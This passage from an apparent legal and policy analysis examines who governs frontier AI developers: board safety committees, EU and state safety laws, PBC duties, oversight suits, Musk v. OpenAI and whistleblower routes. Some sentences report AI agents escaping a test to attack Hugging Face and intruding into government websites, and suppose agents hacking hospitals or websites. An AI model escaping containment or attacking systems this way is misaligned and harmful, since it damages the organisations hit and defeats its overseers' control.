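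A developer that signs the code must define who is responsible for these risks at every level, from the board to the technical teams. It can satisfy this commitment by assigning four jobs:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive who does not also run research or product development.
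- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the other arrangements work, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

Signatories also promise enough staff, money and computing power for these jobs, and a culture in which employees can raise concerns without retaliation. This resembles the British regime for banks, except that the regulator does not approve individuals or fine them personally. Alphabet could presumably give the oversight job to its existing Risk and Compliance Committee. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

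California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the "internal governance practices" that ensure they follow it. The law does not say what those practices should be. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does have one provision that involves directors. Large developers must let staff report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. The provision is valuable because it lets information reach directors without going through managers, though an ordinary email to executives, like the ones OpenAI's employees sent before the Hugging Face attack, would apparently not count as a report. A report filed just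 after one quarterly summary could also take three months to reach directors, by which time the company might have released the model.

| Measure | Status | What it requires of the board or leadership | Does it judge the board's performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or independent body | No |
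| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Describe internal governance; send anonymous staff reports to directors every quarter | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Give auditors regular access to check the developer's compliance | No |

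The annual audits in Illinois could come closest to judging a board. An auditor could check whether a developer's safety committee reviewed test results before a release, but only if the developer's framework requires that review. A developer might therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which is the opposite of what legislators want.

The voluntary White House Accord does not fill this gap, because nobody has to assess what a board committee does with the auditors' reports it receives.

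### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee on its board. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. They would study the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and set up a structure for holding managers to account. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors, could publish a list of willing candidates.

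Fan and Nguyen point to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies as precedent. They read the SEC's regulation as requiring a majority of independent directors, but the provisions they cite mostly require a company to disclose whether it has these committees and how independent the members are. The majority requirement comes from the stock exchanges' listing rules. The comparison still supports a safety committee, because the exchanges do require independent audit committees. But legislators would have to choose between a disclosure rule and a binding rule.

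Requiring three experts would be a big change, since even OpenAI's committee has only two AI researchers. Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but argue that safety justifies the expense. Paying three directors would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on computing power.

Finding the three people would be harder than paying them, because most experts on frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to, and many own shares in one. A strict independence rule could exclude most of the people who understand the technology, while a loose one could let a company appoint its friends. Asking an association of investors to keep the list would not help, since its members make money when AI companies grow quickly.

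The committee would also be weaker than OpenAI's, because it could only recommend measures to the full board, not stop a release by itself. Fan and Nguyen describe its purpose as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". An expert committee might well notice a danger to the public, but ordinary corporate law would still require it to justify acting on that danger as good for the company.

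If the rule were part of state corporate law, a company could also avoid it by moving its legal home to another state, whose corporate law would then govern its board. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A federal law, or a condition of selling models in a large state, would be harder to avoid.

### Should companies keep choosing their own directors?

All six methods leave appointments to the company or to the foundation or trust above it. The best reason for this is accountability. If a regulator chose the directors and a model then caused a disaster, the company could blame the regulator. The regulator would also have a reason to go easy on the board, because a failure by directors it had chosen would be its failure too.

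The other danger is political control. Whoever picks the directors of the leading AI developers could influence the answers hundreds of millions of people get from those companies' models. A president could use the seats to reward allies or to pressure a company that had criticised him. The record of government-appointed directors in other industries gives little reason to think the public would gain much in return.

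But indirect methods still leave room for politics, because a government that cannot choose a bank's directors can still decide how much their shortcomings count. On 4 December 2026 American regulators finalised changes to another bank rating system. Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, describes them as the latest in a series of steps under the Trump administration to give nonfinancial matters less weight.

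The strongest argument against letting companies choose their directors is that directors can meet every criterion and still do whatever managers want. Almost all of Enron's directors were outsiders, and the chair of its audit committee was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The directors would have passed most tests of experience and formal independence. Yet US Senate investigators concluded in 2002 that the board had knowingly allowed risky accounting, and that financial ties to Enron had compromised some directors.

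A power to reject candidates does not solve this. Suppose 50 people meet all the criteria for a three-person safety committee, but only 20 of them would oppose management when the evidence called for it. A random choice of three would have about a 21% chance of including none of those 20. If managers choose the members, can identify the 20 and prefer a quiet committee, they can raise that chance to 100%. The regulator could not reject any of the three, because all of them meet the criteria.

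Having a mission body choose the directors helps only if that body wants people who will object, and no list of qualifications can measure that kind of character. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its five trustees. Aprill made a similar point about the OpenAI directors who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

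A regulator can do more once the directors are in office. It could interview each member of a safety committee alone after a major release, ask what worried them and what they did about it, and compare their answers with the minutes and the safety team's emails. A director who had never asked for anything beyond what managers offered would be easy to spot. The company could keep her, but it would have to explain why to a regulator that could limit its growth.

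## Who can act when directors neglect the public interest?

Investors have most of the legal means to challenge directors who neglect the public interest, but they usually have the least reason to use them. The people a public benefit corporation (PBC) promises to help cannot sue to enforce that promise. An attorney general can act at OpenAI because a charity controls it, but no charity controls Anthropic. Employees are legally protected when they report some dangers, while members of the public mostly cannot act until they are harmed.

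| Who | Legal route | Threshold | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Suit over a PBC's balancing duty | 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth where that is less | An order to reconsider or undo a decision |
| Shareholders | Suit over a failure to monitor | Some stock at the time, and evidence of bad faith | Money for the company; new oversight rules in a settlement |
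| Attorney general | Charity law | A charity's assets or purpose at stake | A court order; removal of the charity's directors |
| Donor or co-founder | Charitable trust claim | A gift for a specific purpose, and a prompt suit | Money for the charity; changes of leadership |
| Anthropic's trustees | Replacing directors | Agreement among the trustees | New directors |
| Employees | Protected report | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger or a breach of the law | Protection from retaliation; perhaps an investigation |
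| Members of the public | Ordinary lawsuit | Usually an actual or imminent injury | Compensation |

### Why the public cannot enforce the balancing duty

PBC directors "can and must" weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). But very few people can enforce this duty.

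Directors owe no duty to the people their company affects, so those people cannot sue the directors for breaching one. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also allows "any action" to enforce the balancing requirement only if the plaintiffs own enough shares, so an attorney general who owns no stock apparently cannot sue either. The earlier version, *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

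These provisions do not affect ordinary legal claims. If a developer's model attacked a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue for the damage, but it could not ask a court to find that the directors had given too little weight to hospitals' interests.

Directors also have strong protection against the stockholders who do qualify to sue. The statute provides a safe harbour for informed and disinterested decisions. It also provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing stockholders' financial interests against other interests, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei could therefore normally count as disinterested when voting on whether to release a model early, even though his shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

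If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance the three interests, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore excuse them from paying damages, since it can do so for anything except disloyalty, bad faith and a few other wrongs. A stockholder who won would probably get a court order for the directors to reconsider, which would do little good if the model were already in use.

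### How listing lowered the threshold

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Two percent of that is $30 billion. The statute counts only outstanding shares, so the actual figure is somewhat lower, but it is still far more than all but the largest investors could afford.

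For a listed company, plaintiffs need to hold only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price of $83, $2 million is 24,097 shares. At the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), it is about 20,600. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 400 people with $5,000 each would qualify. The listing cut the minimum stake by a factor of more than 10,000.

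OpenAI is still unlisted, and at its $852 billion valuation, the 2% stake needed to sue would be worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns more than that, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be among the defendants.

A campaign group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock, but it could not sue on the company's behalf over an earlier board decision, because stockholders in such a suit must have owned stock when the board made the decision. They must also first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly. This is hard to show at Anthropic, where trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board.

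Investors have little financial reason to sue on the public's behalf. In the earlier example, an early release earned an extra $3 billion. An investor with a $2 million stake in a $1.5 trillion company would own about $4,000 of that gain, and would have to pay lawyers to seek an outcome that gives it up. The threshold for suing is just as low for an investor who thinks the board is too cautious, and that investor does have a financial reason to sue.

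### Why bringing a suit is not winning one

The investors in MPower, the student lender, had enough stock to sue but lost. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the court dismissed their complaint with prejudice, so they cannot file it again. They made the court's decision easier by conceding that the committee's members were independent.

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that Cook left open whether a court would apply a stricter test than the safe harbour when a PBC sells control, by examining whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. The safe harbour protected the committee anyway. Cook added that a separate Delaware rule protecting deals approved by disinterested directors would "almost certainly" have led to the same result.

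Greco and Guarnera sensibly advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests, but this will also make future suits harder to win. Suppose Anthropic's directors approve an early release with an estimated 1% risk of catastrophe. A stockholder who sues has a chance if the minutes mention only revenue, but will probably lose if they show that the directors read the estimate, discussed the people at risk and decided that the benefits were greater.

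Under Delaware law, a stockholder with any number of shares can ask to see the minutes before suing, but needs a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Since 2025, the law has mostly limited these inspections to formal records, such as minutes and board papers, which lawyers can prepare with a lawsuit in mind.

Investors can also sue under federal securities law if false statements about safety cost them money. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". An investor could not force him to keep that promise. A securities claim would generally require proof that he didn't mean it when he made it, or that he misstated facts, and any damages would go to investors.

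### Could the duty to monitor reach AI safety?

Directors can also be liable for failing to pay attention. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later cases, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either way, stockholders must show bad faith, and the judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

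*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could succeed. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for receiving food-safety reports. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million.

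The Boeing litigation followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. In 2021, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. The victims' families, who had separate claims against Boeing, got nothing from this settlement.

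Safety is as central to a frontier AI developer as it is to an aircraft maker, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a serious legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, which makes the first kind of claim difficult. The second kind fits recent events better. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's directors would struggle to argue that they didn't know agents might escape a test. Stockholders might cite the later intrusions into government websites as evidence that the directors ignored this warning. OpenAI would answer that it had paused work and spent heavily on monitoring, and directors who try to fix a problem but fail have not acted in bad faith.

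Another difficulty is that many dangerous decisions are legal. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product had let hackers into thousands of its customers' systems. The plaintiffs said the board had neglected cybersecurity, but they did not show that the company had broken a law or that the directors had acted in bad faith. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable under the duty to monitor when they merely misjudge a business risk.

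Laws such as California's SB 53 may narrow this gap. A developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework, so ignoring the framework becomes a failure of legal compliance. Quarterly summaries of anonymous staff reports would also make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about problems.

A claim of this kind may avoid the obstacles in PBC law. The safe harbour protects a "decision", and ignoring a warning often isn't one. The $2 million threshold applies to suits over balancing. Delaware law sets no minimum for ordinary suits on a company's behalf, according to the legal teaching site Open Casebook. No court has yet applied these distinctions to an AI developer.

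Executives have the same duty of oversight as directors within their own areas, as Vice Chancellor Laster held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. That matters when a warning reaches executives but not the board, as employees say happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

Even a successful suit recovers only the company's losses. In the earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe, those losses are at most $50 billion, and the directors' insurance would cover a small fraction of them.

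### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

A charity, unlike a PBC, has an attorney general to protect its purpose, but nobody can force an attorney general to sue. In 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying he did not see how the suit served the state's public interest.

Musk therefore had to rely on his own connection to the charity. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years. A donor normally can't sue over how a charity uses a gift, but courts make exceptions for gifts with a specific purpose. Musk claimed that he gave the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached that charitable trust and enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him take the claims to trial.

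After a three-week trial, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He filed in 2024 and said he had understood the change at OpenAI only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

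The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not rule on the remedies Musk wanted, which included $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because missions tend to erode slowly. OpenAI's change took about six years, from creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to ending the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to show much harm, but by the last step the deadline may have passed. Musk also owned a competitor, so OpenAI could present his suit as an attempt to damage a rival.

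The trial still produced useful information, including Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models and Bret Taylor's about the Foundation's role. Even if the plaintiff loses, a lawsuit can force people to testify about matters a company would otherwise decline to discuss.

The directors of a charity may be better placed to act than its donors. A California statute lets a sitting director sue over a breach of a charitable trust. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court would have to decide whether the statute applies. If it does, Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue over a decision that they both voted against but the Foundation's other nine directors approved.

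### Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their purpose?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can replace directors who neglect the public interest, but they probably can't enforce the balancing duty in court on their own. According to HeadTopics, the trust owns a single Class T share, which the trustees cannot sell. That share is far less than 2% of the company and is very unlikely to have a market value of $2 million.

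The company and some long-standing stockholders can sue negligent trustees, but Morley and colleagues do not list anyone who can sue as a representative of the public. A court could order trustees to do their duty or, in a serious case, remove them.

These enforcers have much more reason to act against trustees who are too strict than against trustees who are too passive, because passive trustees leave managers and investors alone. When the trust left a board seat empty for at least five months in 2026, Anthropic or a large enough group of stockholders might have asked a court to intervene, but the vacancy did them no obvious harm. Anthropic's board also decides whether the company sues, and the trustees elect most of that board.

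A dissenting trustee is a more promising enforcer. Under general trust law, a trustee can ask a court to stop fellow trustees from breaching their duties. However, LTBT trustees serve one-year terms, so a dissenter is easy to replace.

Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably doesn't count as charitable because its purpose includes stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic could fill this gap in supervision by naming an independent enforcer in the trust agreement, such as a retired judge with a small budget and the right to see the trustees' records. Delaware law allows the founders of a purpose trust to appoint an enforcer.

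### What employees may report, and to whom

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to newspapers.

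An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and to make the employer pay the legal fees. An employee's report doesn't halt a release, but it could prompt an investigation. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law but may not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. Workers can report internally or directly to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if the workers have good reason to believe that danger is imminent.

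Anthropic's stock market listing has given its staff another way to act. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. A researcher who knew that the company had lied to investors about a safety test could report it under this protection.

### What members of the public can do

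Members of the public can try to sue a developer without relying on its directors' duties. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to show an injury that has happened or is imminent, so a small chance of a catastrophe at an unknown date may not be enough.

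People who have already suffered harm have a better case. The operator of a website hacked by an AI agent could claim its costs, but would have to prove that the developer was responsible for what the agent did. A large award would give every board a financial reason to be careful, regardless of its charter.

California also lets private citizens ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name over the misuse of charitable assets. The attorney general can refuse, and keeps control of any approved case. This procedure might apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but would not apply to Anthropic's directors or trustees.
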